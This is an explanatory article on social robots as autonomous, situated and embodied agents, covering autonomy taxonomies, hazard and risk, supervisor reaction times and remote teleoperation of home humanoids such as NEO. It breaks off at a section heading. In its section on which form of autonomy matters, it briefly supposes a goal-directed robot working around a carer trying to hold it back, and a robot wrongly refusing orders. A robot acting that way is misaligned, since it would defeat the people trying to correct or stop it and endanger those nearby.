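# Social robots as autonomous, situated and embodied agents: what the three properties mean and how each affects safety

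## What a social robot is

A social robot is a robot with a physical body that interacts with people through speech, gesture, gaze or other behaviour that they read as social. Care homes use small ones as companions for residents, hotels use humanoid ones to greet guests, and at least one company sends them into private homes to do housework. Engineers kept early industrial robots apart from people. Social robots work beside untrained people who may be old, ill or very young, so a fault that would dent a fence in a factory may injure someone.

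Three properties of social robots matter for safety. A social robot is partially autonomous, which means it does some, but not all, of its sensing, deciding and acting without a human operator. It is situated in a changing environment, which it senses and alters by acting. It is embodied, with a physical body that can touch, push, fall and be seen in the same space as people. Each property comes in degrees. A robot may drive itself down a corridor but need remote help with a door. One with a single microphone senses less of a room than one with cameras and touch sensors, and a toy-sized body can do less damage than an adult-sized one.

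### Definitions

*A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots* (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2002) traces the field to two robotic tortoises that Grey Walter built in the late 1940s. Each had a headlamp and steered towards light, so the two circled one another as if dancing. They looked social, but neither recognised the other or sent it any signal. In the early 1990s researchers built groups of ant-like robots that coordinated by altering their shared surroundings. Any robot in such a swarm can replace any other. By contrast, Kerstin Dautenhahn and Aude Billard proposed a definition of social robots for groups in which individuals matter, as they do among people.

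Under their definition, which Fong and colleagues quote, a social robot has a body and belongs to a mixed group of robots or humans. It can recognise the other members and engage with them socially. It has a history, meaning that it interprets the world in terms of its own experience, and it communicates explicitly with the others and learns from them. These conditions are demanding enough that a museum guide robot that treats every visitor alike would probably not meet them, yet Fong and colleagues count such guides among the social robots of their day.

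For their own survey they use a looser term, "socially interactive robots", for robots in which social interaction plays a key role. The traits they list include perceiving or expressing emotion, holding a dialogue, using natural cues such as gaze, maintaining relationships and showing a distinctive character. They chose the term partly to distinguish these robots from teleoperated ones, whose movements a person controls from a distance. Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro (2019), in *An extended framework for characterizing social robots*, use much the same list but require only one of the abilities.

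*On autonomous robots* (Bekey, 1998) is a better source for the physical side. It distinguishes robots from software agents by calling them embodied agents situated in the real world. People can touch, see and hear a robot, and it can exert force on other objects. It also has mass and inertia, its measurements contain noise, and its parts break. Its surroundings keep changing, so nobody can predict their features accurately. Bekey was writing about robots in general, including harvesters, so he doesn't require social behaviour.

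Baraka and colleagues combine the two sides in a framework of seven dimensions: appearance, social capabilities, purpose, relational role, autonomy and intelligence, proximity, and the timing of the interaction. They define autonomy as how far a robot can carry out its tasks "without external intervention". They chose "intervention" over "interaction" because a robot that chats with residents all day is no less autonomous. Autonomy also does not imply intelligence, since a simple factory machine can run unattended with hardly any.

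Definitions of a social robot differ on whether it needs a body. In *The Design Space of Social Robots*, Skillicorn, Billingsley and Williams (2018) first require a "locus of interaction", meaning that the system operates in a particular place and a person has to be there to interact with it. A phone assistant meets this requirement, unlike a web server. They then add autonomy, intelligence, the ability to model people and finally the ability to communicate with them. A physical body is optional at every step. They point out that people can be sociable over the telephone and that HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is plainly a social agent. *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) instead uses a model in which a robot is embodied by definition and its actions can change the physical state of the world.

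Skillicorn and colleagues are probably right about conversation. But a definition meant for thinking about safety should still include the body, because a voice on the telephone can deceive or upset a listener but can't knock them over.

### Levels of social behaviour

Robots also differ in how much lies behind their social behaviour. Fong and colleagues list seven classes, of which the first four come from the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal:

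- Socially evocative robots rely on people's tendency to treat things as if they were human, and on the feelings that come with caring for them.
- Social interface robots use human-like cues such as speech and gesture, usually with only a shallow model of social life behind them.
- Socially receptive robots are passive but can learn from people, for example by imitation.
- Sociable robots approach people on their own initiative, to satisfy social drives that their designers built in.
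- Socially situated robots perceive and react to a social environment, and can tell other social agents from objects. (This is narrower than "situated" on its own, which covers any changing environment.)
- Socially embedded robots also interact with the people and other agents around them, and have at least a partial grasp of conventions such as taking turns.
- Socially intelligent robots show aspects of human social intelligence, on the basis of deep models of human thought.

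It is unclear whether this is one scale or several. Baraka and colleagues raise the question and answer it with a map that plots the depth of a robot's social cognition against how socially able people think it is. Evocative robots have the least depth but still seem fairly able. The map is an illustration, not based on measurements, but the researchers do warn designers about the gap between a robot's depth and its apparent ability, because people need an accurate idea of a robot's intelligence to trust it to the right degree.

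### How such a robot works

Suppose a resident asks a home robot for a glass of water. Cameras and microphones record the room, while sensors in the joints measure the position of each limb. Perception software turns these signals into a description that includes a person on the sofa, a glass on the counter and a spoken request. A planner then picks the steps, such as driving to the counter, grasping the glass, filling it and carrying it back. In older robots, programmers wrote the planner's rules by hand. In many newer ones, the planner is a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, or a robot foundation model, a large trained model that turns camera images and language into plans or movements. A motion controller converts each step into commands for the motors, which move the wheels, arm and hand.

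The movement changes the scene, the sensors record the change, and the cycle starts again. Bekey summarizes this loop in the usual way, describing a robot as a machine that "senses, thinks and acts". In practice, several loops run at different speeds. The controller may correct the motors hundreds of times a second, while a planner built on a large model may need a second or more for each answer. If a child steps in front of the robot before the planner answers, only the fast loop can react, and only if engineers have given it the sensors and rules to do so.

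Baraka and colleagues divide the work more finely, into perceiving, modelling, planning and executing, with learning added in some robots. Modelling covers people as well as objects, so the robot may estimate what someone intends or is about to do. Execution has social as well as physical limits. For example, it may be wrong for a robot to pass between two people in conversation even when nothing blocks its path.

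A human can take over any of these stages. Baraka and colleagues cite robots whose perception is entirely under human control, and others that rely on a person to check whether a plan is suitable. Researchers often control the whole robot remotely, sometimes without telling the people who meet it. This is called "Wizard of Oz". Open Roboethics' *A Short Glossary of Terms and Concepts in Human-Robot Interaction and Robotics* explains that the hidden person may control the speech, the gestures, the navigation or all of them. A demonstration therefore shows little about a robot's own abilities unless viewers know which functions a person controlled.

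### Hazard, risk and oversight

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday English treats as synonyms. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving robot arm or a hot pan. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. An arm moving at a given speed is the same hazard behind a fence as in a kitchen, but the risk is far greater in the kitchen because someone may be in the way.

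An invented example shows how the parts combine. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of toppling on any given day, and somebody is within its reach for a tenth of the day. If the two are independent, the chance that it topples with a person in reach is about 1 in 100,000 per day. The same probability can mean very different risks, since a light robot might cause a bruise and a heavy one a broken hip. Independence is also doubtful, because a robot may be more likely to topple when someone leans on it.

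Oversight is people's ability to notice what a robot is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. It requires all of these abilities. A person who sees the robot reach for the wrong pill bottle but can't stop it doesn't have oversight, and neither does a person whose stop command arrives after the patient has swallowed the pill.

Whether someone has this ability depends on their role. Open Roboethics distinguishes a supervisor, who monitors the overall situation, from an operator, who can adjust the robot's software or take over its movements. A bystander, who only shares the robot's space, needs some idea of how it behaves to foresee the consequences of its actions, but cannot change its goals. The people nearest to a social robot's hazards are often bystanders or users with little more control, while the operator, if there is one, may be in another building.

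### Borderline cases

Seven machines test the definition. The entries describe typical products, and individual models differ.

| Machine | Partial autonomy | Situated | Embodied | Social behaviour | Social robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telepresence robot | Little or none; a remote person drives it | Yes, mostly through the operator | Yes | Yes, but the operator's | Disputed |
| Smart speaker | Some | Weakly; it hears a room and makes sound | A casing with no moving limbs | Speech | No, though some researchers would drop the need for a body |
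| Screen avatar | Some | Weakly, if it has a camera or microphone | No | Speech, face, gaze | No, with the same dispute |
| Caged factory arm | Runs unattended, in a fixed routine | Barely; the cage keeps most change out | Yes, and powerful | None | No |
| Robot vacuum | High, for one task | Yes | Yes, but small and low | None by design | Usually no |
| Talking AI toy | Some, mainly in conversation | Weakly | Yes, often without motors | Speech, character | Disputed |
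| Home humanoid | Partial, often with teleoperation | Yes | Yes | Speech, gesture, gaze | Yes |

The telepresence robot is the hardest of these to classify. It has a body in the room and people interact socially through it, but the social behaviour comes from the person at the other end. Fong and colleagues set teleoperation apart from their subject, yet they also mention robots that represent a person and may have to act socially to convey what that person means. Baraka and colleagues include such robots as a robot "as you". The case for including a telepresence robot is stronger for models with some autonomy of their own, such as those that keep a polite distance or turn towards whoever is speaking without a command from the operator.

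Skillicorn and colleagues would treat the smart speaker and the screen avatar as agents that lack only a specialised body. Under the definition used here, neither is a robot, because neither can push or grasp anything. The avatar would count as a robot if its face were mounted on a motorised base with sensors.

Researchers agree that factory arms are not social but disagree about whether they are autonomous. Bekey judges autonomy by a machine's ability to cope with an unpredictable world, and denies that manufacturing arms are autonomous agents even when they can adapt a little. Baraka and colleagues judge it by a machine's ability to work without human intervention, and give the traditional manufacturing machine as an example of full autonomy with very low intelligence.

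A robot vacuum is autonomous, situated and embodied, but it has no social purpose. Its owner may still treat it as a pet, and it could count as a social robot if the only requirement is behaviour that people read as social. Robohub's *Understanding social robotics* (2017) defines a social robot as a robot plus a social interface, so a cleaning robot would qualify once it signalled its next move by glancing at the mop. Skillicorn and colleagues would even include a robot that never communicates, provided it moves through a crowd by modelling how each person is likely to move.

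Whether a talking toy is a social robot depends on what its body does. A plush animal that converses through a language model but cannot move is close to a smart speaker. One that turns its head, grips a finger or rolls after a child is a small social robot. Baraka and colleagues list Furby, an animatronic toy from before the era of language models, among robots for entertainment.

The home humanoid is the clearest case of a social robot, though it may not be fully autonomous. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, reports that most uses of humanoids are still specialised and often require teleoperation. Global Times' *From hotels to homes, China's service robots move beyond showrooms* (2026) reports that at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, where robots made hotel beds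 and did laundry, autonomous runs counted for twice as much as teleoperated ones.

### Social robots in use in 2026

No sales figure covers social robots specifically, because the industry counts robots by application. The 238 suppliers in IFR's sample sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before. Nearly half of them move goods. Hospitality robots are the second-largest group. Most of them guide visitors, give information in public places or provide telepresence, so this group probably includes many of the social robots. Suppliers also sold about 7,000 humanoids taller than 140 cm and almost 34.2 million consumer robots, mainly domestic machines. IFR does not scale its sample up to the whole industry, so the true totals may be higher.

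Elder care is the best-documented setting. In Singapore, an eldercare agency and a university planned a six-month study from February 2026 with around 70 older people at four centres, using two robots, Lovot and Kebbi. Lovot is just under knee-high, moves on wheels, flaps its arms and recognises faces. It cannot speak and answers with baby-like noises. The agency's chief operating officer told The Straits Times (*Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore*) that in an informal trial the year before, some residents who normally kept silent began to talk or sing to the robots after a week. He is an interested party and the trial had no comparison group, which is presumably why a formal study followed. He added that the robots would not replace staff in supervision or decision-making.

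Danish and Swedish care facilities have been trialling 22 Lovot robots since August 2025, according to *Nähe auf Knopfdruck*, an article in the Austrian magazine *trend*. The consultant who runs the trial for several municipalities says staff do not want to give the robots back. A Lovot cannot fetch a glass of water or open a door, so its physical hazards are modest.

*How large is China's companion robot market?*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes a nursing home in Shenzhen where a humanoid leads tai chi, a small walking robot listens to residents' stories and offers comfort, and a wheeled humanoid delivers supplies and folds clothes. One robot maker told the newspaper that a Shanghai hotel uses eight of its robots, including a humanoid that greets guests, while many other hotel robots are still in testing. Private homes are the newest setting. X Square Robot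 began offering housekeeping visits with a partner company in March 2026 and reports several hundred bookings. On these visits, the robot works alongside a human cleaner.

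## What partial autonomy means

Researchers disagree about whether a factory arm is autonomous because they use the word in different senses, and "partial autonomy" is just as ambiguous. It can describe a robot that a person drives half the time, one that chooses its route but not its destination, or one that recites a fixed script with nobody at the controls. These robots can fail in different ways, so calling one "70% autonomous" would help little in judging its safety.

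### Weak and strong autonomy

In *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, Scheutz and Crowell distinguish weak autonomy from strong autonomy. A robot is weakly autonomous if it can do something without human intervention, such as move from point A to point B. A strongly autonomous agent uses its abilities to pursue its goals and decides how to pursue them without anyone else's involvement. A hotel robot that follows a painted line to a guest's door is only weakly autonomous. To be strongly autonomous, it would need some internal representation of its goal and a way to choose between actions, so that it could take another lift if the first one broke down.

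Human autonomy requires still more. Scheutz and Crowell quote a philosophical account in which autonomous people govern themselves and are accountable for their actions because they decide what to do. Scheutz and Crowell deny that robots of their day or the near future could be accountable in this way, because these robots lack the necessary self-awareness. If they are right, calling a robot autonomous does not shift blame away from the people who built, sold or ran it.

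A robot can also be strongly autonomous without choosing its own goals. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* uses an older distinction between self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without outside help, and self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. A home robot told to tidy the kitchen may need no help and may decide what to pick up first, but it did not choose that goal.

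The same paper cites Castelfranchi, who treats autonomy as a relation between two agents with respect to a task. For example, a robot might depend on a remote operator to open a door but not to drive down the corridor, and it might not depend on its owner for either task. Asking whether a robot is autonomous therefore makes little sense without saying from whom and for what. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* similarly describes autonomy as a relationship between system, task and context.

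### The single scale of human involvement

*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) found that researchers in human-robot interaction usually treat autonomy as a single scale, on which a robot scores higher the less a human operator does. The best-known example outside robotics is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation).

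Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers published an influential framework for robot autonomy in 2014. They define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan based on what it senses, and act to reach a goal without external control. The goal may come from a person or from the robot. The framework assigns each of the three functions to the human, the robot or both. For example, a home robot might be asked to fetch a glass of water. At the lowest level of autonomy, a remote operator watches the camera feed, picks out the glass and moves the arm. At a middle level, the robot finds three glasses, the operator chooses one, and the robot grasps it. At the highest level, the robot finds, chooses and grasps the glass without the operator's help.

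This is more useful than a single label such as "semi-autonomous" because it shows where a person is involved. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and Bruno, 2025) went further and recorded who handled each sense and each kind of output in 70 studies from 2019 to mid-2023. Socially assistive robots are social robots that help people, for example with exercise or lessons. Robots handled their own vision in 49% of the studies and a human handled it in 24%, while the rest did not use vision. For movement, the shares were 67% and 24%. Touch was the only sense that robots always handled themselves, often through a tablet. Operators took over hearing essentially to get perfect speech recognition, which the automatic systems of the time could not provide.

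Maure and Bruno classed 69% of the robots as fully autonomous, 17% as semi-autonomous and 14% as non-autonomous. These figures don't describe the field as a whole, because they chose search terms that favour robots with some autonomy. "Fully autonomous" means only that no human handles any of the robot's sensing or action during the session, so a robot that recites a fixed speech and ignores its listener would qualify.

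Goodrich and colleagues distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation roughly means that a machine carries out a fixed pattern of action, whether or not it has the desired effect. An autonomous system takes changes in its surroundings into account. A toaster with a timer is automated and will burn some kinds of bread, whereas one that senses how brown the toast is would have a little autonomy. Both toasters get the same score on a scale of human involvement, because nobody intervenes in either.

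### Six forms of autonomy

To find out what researchers mean when they call a robot autonomous, Kim and colleagues searched four leading human-robot interaction venues for papers up to July 2023 with a word such as "autonomy" or "autonomous" in the title, abstract or keywords. This left 500 full papers. Of these, 235 state or imply a definition, but only 98 state one explicitly. Another 238 use the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". In the remaining 27, it appears only in a summary of earlier work or refers to human autonomy.

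Kim and colleagues built a taxonomy of six forms of autonomy from these papers and from philosophy, psychology and other fields. The last column gives the number of papers that define autonomy in each way. The numbers add up to more than 235 because a paper can use several forms.

| Form | What it measures | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | How far no human operator is involved while the robot runs | A vacuum cleans a room with nobody steering it | 178 |
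| Shared | How far the operator and the robot both take part intentionally | An arm picks items off a shelf while a person controls its direction and speed | 49 |
| Cognitive | How far the robot perceives, reasons, decides and learns | A robot works out a new way to grasp something when the preset one fails | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | How far the robot's behaviour is open before it starts to run | A robot receives a destination, not a list of turns | 18 |
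| Physical | How far the robot takes physical action | A robot roams a room instead of staying in a pen | 4 |
| Intentional | How far the robot pursues a goal that it represents internally | A game-playing robot picks the move most likely to win | 3 |

In shared autonomy, the human and the robot can have control at the same time, as with the arm listed in the table, or they can take turns. Sharing is highest when both are about equally involved, and there is none if either has no control.

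Cognitive autonomy includes both ordinary decision-making and moral autonomy, which is the ability to use moral reasoning to select actions. Physical autonomy includes both movement and energy, so a drone that recharges itself has more of it than one that needs a person to change the battery. The same machine can also switch between levels of autonomy. Kim and colleagues mention a walking aid that a person can use as a passive device or set to drive up to the user by itself.

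Non-deterministic autonomy is the least settled of the six. Kim and colleagues suggest that one could measure it by the number of conditions in a program or the range of environments the program can handle, but they note that the program would still determine what the robot does in any given context. The name is slightly misleading because this kind of autonomy depends on whether the designers fixed the behaviour in advance, which they may not have done even if the software contains no randomness.

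In the review, 76% of the papers that define autonomy use the operational sense, and Kim and colleagues assume that most of the papers that use the label without defining it have the same sense in mind. The smaller counts are less certain because, after four researchers annotated 40 papers together to agree on a procedure, only one person classified each of the other 460, except in ambiguous cases. Only three papers use the intentional sense, so it is better understood as a proposal than as a report of how researchers use the word.

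### Why one scale is not enough

It is an important proposal all the same. Let *h* stand for how involved the human operator is and *r* for how involved the robot is in pursuing a goal, each between 0 and 1. A single scale assumes that *r* = 1 − *h*, so that 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot. Kim and colleagues drop this assumption and let the two vary independently. Operational autonomy is then 1 − *h*, which they call human "disinvolvement", and intentional autonomy is *r*. (The numbers are only for illustration, since nobody has an agreed way to measure either quantity.)

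An operator is heavily involved both in driving a teleoperated robot and in commanding a swarm of drones, so *h* might be 0.9 for each, and a single scale puts them at the same point. But the teleoperated robot does nothing without its driver, while each drone steers towards a goal, so on a second axis *r* might be 0.1 for the robot and 0.9 for the swarm. A single scale also fails when both values are low. Kim and colleagues describe a robot that wanders at random through a building. It has no operator and no goal, so *h* and *r* are both close to zero, but on a single scale they would have to add up to 1.

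The difference matters most when the connection fails. Without commands, a purely teleoperated robot will probably do nothing, which is safe if it is standing in a corridor but perhaps not if it is holding a patient's arm. The drones may continue towards their goal with nobody watching. An engineer who knew only that both systems had "low autonomy" might program them to respond to a lost signal in the same way.

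Kim and colleagues link the two axes to two ideas in the literature on human autonomy. Operational autonomy resembles independence from outside control, and intentional autonomy resembles self-determination. A child whose parents have grounded her has lost some independence, but she still has goals and makes decisions. Similarly, a robot under close supervision may still pursue a goal of its own accord, in the limited sense that it selects actions to reach that goal.

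It can be hard to tell whether a robot has intentional autonomy, which requires that the robot "knows" its goal. Kim and colleagues mean that the robot has an internal representation that keeps it on target. They do not require self-awareness. An engineer can find the goal in the code of a hand-written planner, but a robot foundation model may have no line of code that specifies it. An observer would then have to infer the goal from what the robot does across many situations.

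### Testing the concepts

Researchers often run Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls the robot, because the technology isn't ready or because they want to see how people would react to a robot that nobody can build yet. Kim and colleagues rate such robots as having little or no operational autonomy because they assume that the operator performs every action. Maure and Bruno use "Wizard of Oz" more broadly, for any amount of human control over some or all functions. Under their usage, the term would still apply to a study in which the robot navigated by itself while a person in the next room typed its replies.

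Participants may believe that the robot does everything itself, so Scheutz and Crowell treat perceived autonomy as a separate dimension. A Wizard of Oz study can show how people behave around a robot they think is autonomous, but it is poor evidence that the autonomous version would be safe, because the hidden operator also supplies judgement. The operator may stop the robot when a child crawls towards it, and nobody will record this as a software failure. Maure and Bruno report that researchers also complain that participants are really interacting with another human through a machine, and that the method makes the operator deceive them.

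Kim and colleagues use the Roomba, a robot vacuum, as an example of full operational autonomy because it can clean an assigned area without help. They also describe an owner who carries a vacuum from room to room and lets it clean each one, which they class as shared autonomy, with the human and the robot taking turns. Both descriptions are right because the vacuum is autonomous when the task is to clean a room, but only partly autonomous when the task is to clean a house. Its intentional autonomy depends on the model. A vacuum that maps the floor and tracks what it has covered has a goal in the required sense, while one that bounces off walls at random is closer to the wandering robot.

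A robot's level of autonomy is harder to determine if the robot keeps learning after it is sold. NEO, a humanoid for private homes from the company 1X, does basic tasks by itself, and its owner can book an employee to control it remotely for unfamiliar ones. According to SMARTmania, a Czech technology magazine, each of these sessions also helps to train the model that runs the robot. A NEO's operational autonomy may therefore increase without any change in hardware, and it may differ from task to task.

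NEO also makes it harder to separate human involvement before the robot runs from involvement while it runs, as Kim and colleagues do. An employee who guides the robot through a task is its operator at the time, but if the company later updates the model with the recording, the employee has also helped to shape the robot's future behavior. The robot's non-deterministic autonomy is high in any case. In January 2026, 1X presented a model that generates a short video of how a task should look and then converts it into movements, so no programmer specifies those movements in advance. However, the company sets some limits beforehand and blocks cooking entirely at first.

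In October 2024, Tesla demonstrated its Optimus humanoid robots, which poured drinks for guests and chatted with them. SMARTmania reports that people controlled part of this work remotely, and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did not mention it on stage. The demonstration was thus partly like a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden operator controls the robot. Calling the robots "partly teleoperated" is accurate but doesn't specify which functions people controlled. If people supplied the conversation and software kept the robots upright, the event gave some evidence about balance and none about dialogue. If people also guided the hands, it showed little about whether an Optimus can pour a drink without spilling it on someone. Guests couldn't tell from the robots' behaviour which of these was true.

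### Autonomy and trust

The same confusion may explain some contradictory findings about trust. Kim and colleagues point to Schneider and Kummert (2021), who linked greater autonomy in an exercise robot to more trust, and to Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2022), who linked greater autonomy to less trust in a field study of a robot in a public place. Both findings could be right, because Schneider and Kummert seem to have used autonomy to mean how little a human intervened, and Babel and colleagues to mean the robot's cognitive abilities. People might welcome an exercise robot that adjusts the programme without help, but be wary of a robot in a public place that seems to choose its own actions.

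This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two studies also differ in other ways that could affect trust. Someone who exercises with a robot has agreed to do so and can see what it is for, unlike a passer-by who comes across one in public. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary operational and cognitive autonomy independently, with the same robot and task.

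Some people also hold both attitudes at once. *Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2022) found ambivalence towards autonomous robots in a student sample. The students hoped robots would be useful and good company, but worried about privacy, security and losing their own autonomy. They were less concerned about physical injury. An average trust score could hide this ambivalence, because a person with strong hopes and strong fears may get the same score as someone who doesn't care.

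Beliefs about a robot's autonomy can change what people do as well as what they report. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Torre and colleagues (2021) in which participants were less likely to swerve to avoid a collision with an autonomous robot than with a teleoperated one. One possible explanation is that they expected the autonomous robot to give way. If so, a label on the robot could change the risk of a collision even if the robot stayed the same. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2017) found that people also judged a robot more autonomous and more intelligent when it looked more human and came with a story instead of only a manual. A humanlike body could therefore encourage overtrust, in which people rely on a robot more than its reliability warrants, even when the software is no better.

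### Which form matters for which safety question

Operational autonomy most directly affects oversight. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* explains that a person must attend to a fully teleoperated robot throughout a task, whereas the user of a more autonomous delivery robot can give it an order and leave it alone until the next one. How long people can neglect a robot is a useful measure of its autonomy, and also roughly how long a mistake may go unnoticed. With shared autonomy, it may also be unclear whether the operator or the robot is in control at a given moment. Neither will watch for obstacles if the operator thinks the robot is doing so and the robot's software leaves this to the operator.

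One needs to know a robot's intentional autonomy to predict what it will do when nobody is instructing it, or when a person is standing between it and its target. A robot with a goal may look for another way round an obstacle, which is helpful if the obstacle is a chair but dangerous if it is a carer trying to hold the robot back.

Non-deterministic autonomy limits what testing before sale can show. An engineer can run a scripted greeting from start to finish and check whether any movement could trap fingers. If the robot instead generates its movements in response to the room, a test covers only the situations that someone thought to include. If the robot also learns after sale, the test results may go out of date.

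Cognitive autonomy affects whether a robot can recognise a hazard. A robot that can't tell a hot drink from a cold one will hand over both in the same way. More cognitive autonomy is not always safer, because a robot that reasons well enough to refuse a bad order might also refuse one it should follow.

A robot's physical autonomy limits how much harm its failures can do. A small robot that never leaves the table can't trip anyone on the stairs, even if its judgement is poor. A large humanoid with a fixed script has very little cognitive autonomy, but it can still hit the person next to it when it raises its arm. Energy also matters, because a robot that returns to its own charger can be moving around a care home at three in the morning, when there may be one nurse on the floor.

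## How partial autonomy changes supervision and responsibility

The supervisor of a robot that works unaided for hours has almost nothing to do until something goes wrong, and then has perhaps a few seconds to intervene. She has to notice the problem, then work out where the robot is, what it is holding, who is nearby and what it was about to do. She then has to take control and send a command. The robot keeps moving until it receives that command, unless its own software stops it.

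### How far a robot moves before anyone can stop it

The distance a robot travels between the start of a fault and the start of its response equals its speed multiplied by the total reaction time. Suppose a robot is moving at 1 m/s, a slow walk, towards a child on the floor. One operator watches only this robot, while the other watches several. The delays below are invented.

| Step | Watching one robot | Watching several |
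|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| She notices the fault | 0.5 s | 4.0 s |
| She understands the scene | 0.8 s | 2.0 s |
| She takes over and sends a command | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| The command reaches the robot | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Total reaction time | 2.2 s | 7.9 s |
| Distance at 1 m/s | 2.2 m | 7.9 m |

The robot also needs some distance to brake. 1X's product page for its home humanoid, NEO, lists a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, at which the distances would be about 3.1 m and 11 m. Halving both network delays would save only 0.2 seconds, whereas divided attention adds 5.7.

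Takeover times vary widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They would probably have been faster in an emergency, but they were also sitting in the vehicle and had a signal telling them when to act, advantages that a robot's supervisor may lack.

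The same formula gives a speed limit. If the child is one metre away and the operator needs 2.2 seconds, the robot has to move at less than about 0.45 m/s for her to have any chance of stopping it in time. Even an alert operator is too slow to stop a blow from the robot's arm. The 1X page lists a hand speed of 8 m/s, which covers half a metre in a sixteenth of a second. Protection against a blow therefore has to come from the robot itself, for example through limits on speed and force.

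If the connection fails, the robot receives no commands. Engineers usually add a timer that makes the robot stop, or take another preset action, when it has received no signal for a set time. With a half-second timer, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another half metre before the timer runs out. A much shorter timer would make the robot stop whenever the Wi-Fi dropped briefly. Stopping can also be unsafe, particularly for a robot that needs power to keep its balance.

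A fault in a remote operator's equipment can disable a robot in a customer's home. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sends remotely piloted humanoids to clean homes. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review test in which a Tau robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the booked hour was over. A cofounder blamed the stalls on heat, which had shut down the remote pilot's equipment. Nobody reported an injury.

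### Bainbridge's argument

Supervision may not become easier as robots improve, even though they need help less often. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable. But designers can only automate the parts they understand well enough to specify, so the operator is left with the parts they could not work out how to automate.

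The operator is then badly placed to do these parts. Her manual skills fade because she rarely intervenes. When she does have to intervene, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. She also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which people build up by controlling it, and she has only been watching. Bainbridge cites research which suggests that people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to intervene, may need the most investment in training.

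The problem Bainbridge describes arises with home robots once the robot does most of the work. A pilot who controls every movement avoids it, because she gets constant practice and knows what the robot is doing. If one person instead supervises 20 robots, and each needs help once in 40 hours of work, she will have to intervene about once every two hours, each time in a home she may never have seen. That is rare enough for her attention to drift. But she gets 20 times as much practice as someone supervising a single robot, so supervising a fleet remotely may reduce the loss of skill even though it divides her attention. Simulators could also help, but Bainbridge points out that they can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

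### NEO's Expert Mode

1X treats remote human operation as a feature of NEO. Owners can book sessions in which an employee operates the robot remotely, which the company calls Expert Mode. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* gives the fullest description. The expert works in the United States, wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about adult eye level. Owners can also pilot NEO themselves from anywhere in the world with a phone and a headset.

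According to SMARTmania, 1X promises that an expert can connect only if the owner has scheduled the session and then lets the expert in by voice or phone. Ynetnews' *NEO* instead describes an app in which the owner sets time windows when operators may take control. The second version is weaker if it lets an operator connect at any time within the window.

The lighted rings at NEO's ears change colour while an expert is connected. The same rings also show the robot's battery level and attention, according to the 1X page, so a guest would need to know the colour code to realise that a stranger was looking at her.

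The company also promises to blur people in the picture and to let owners mark rooms as off limits. According to SMARTmania, NEO never enters a forbidden room, so it can't clean a bathroom that the owner has marked, while Ynetnews describes the ban as applying to remote control. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* says only that NEO can "potentially" blur people.

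Journalists have confirmed that people operate the robot, but not that these protections work. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, retells a test by Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal. A 1X operator controlled NEO throughout as it loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water. SMARTmania adds that in an early press test the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle from the fridge, and nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. None of these accounts describes an attempt to connect without permission, to steer the robot into a forbidden room or to check what the blurred picture shows, so for now the only evidence for the protections is the maker's word.

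Компьютерра reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, expects human operators to do a considerable part of NEO's work at first, and that early buyers have to accept that an employee will see them and their home. But OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X has not specified which functions will work fully autonomously at launch. Buyers therefore can't tell how often an operator would need to take over.

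No one can learn this from ordinary customers yet either. 1X opened orders in October 2025. In an April 2026 press release, 1X (2026) reported that robots from its new Californian factory were going to its laboratory and to internal home testing, and that it planned to ship to customers later in the year. SMARTmania writes that employees got the first ones to try at home. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target for deliveries to private customers. Prothom Alo's *মানবাকৃতির রোবট সহকারী নাকি ঘরের ভেতরের চোখ*, a column in a Bangladeshi newspaper, also describes US delivery in 2026 as a plan. By late November 2026, no reliable report had confirmed that a paying customer had received a NEO.

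### The remote human as safeguard and intruder

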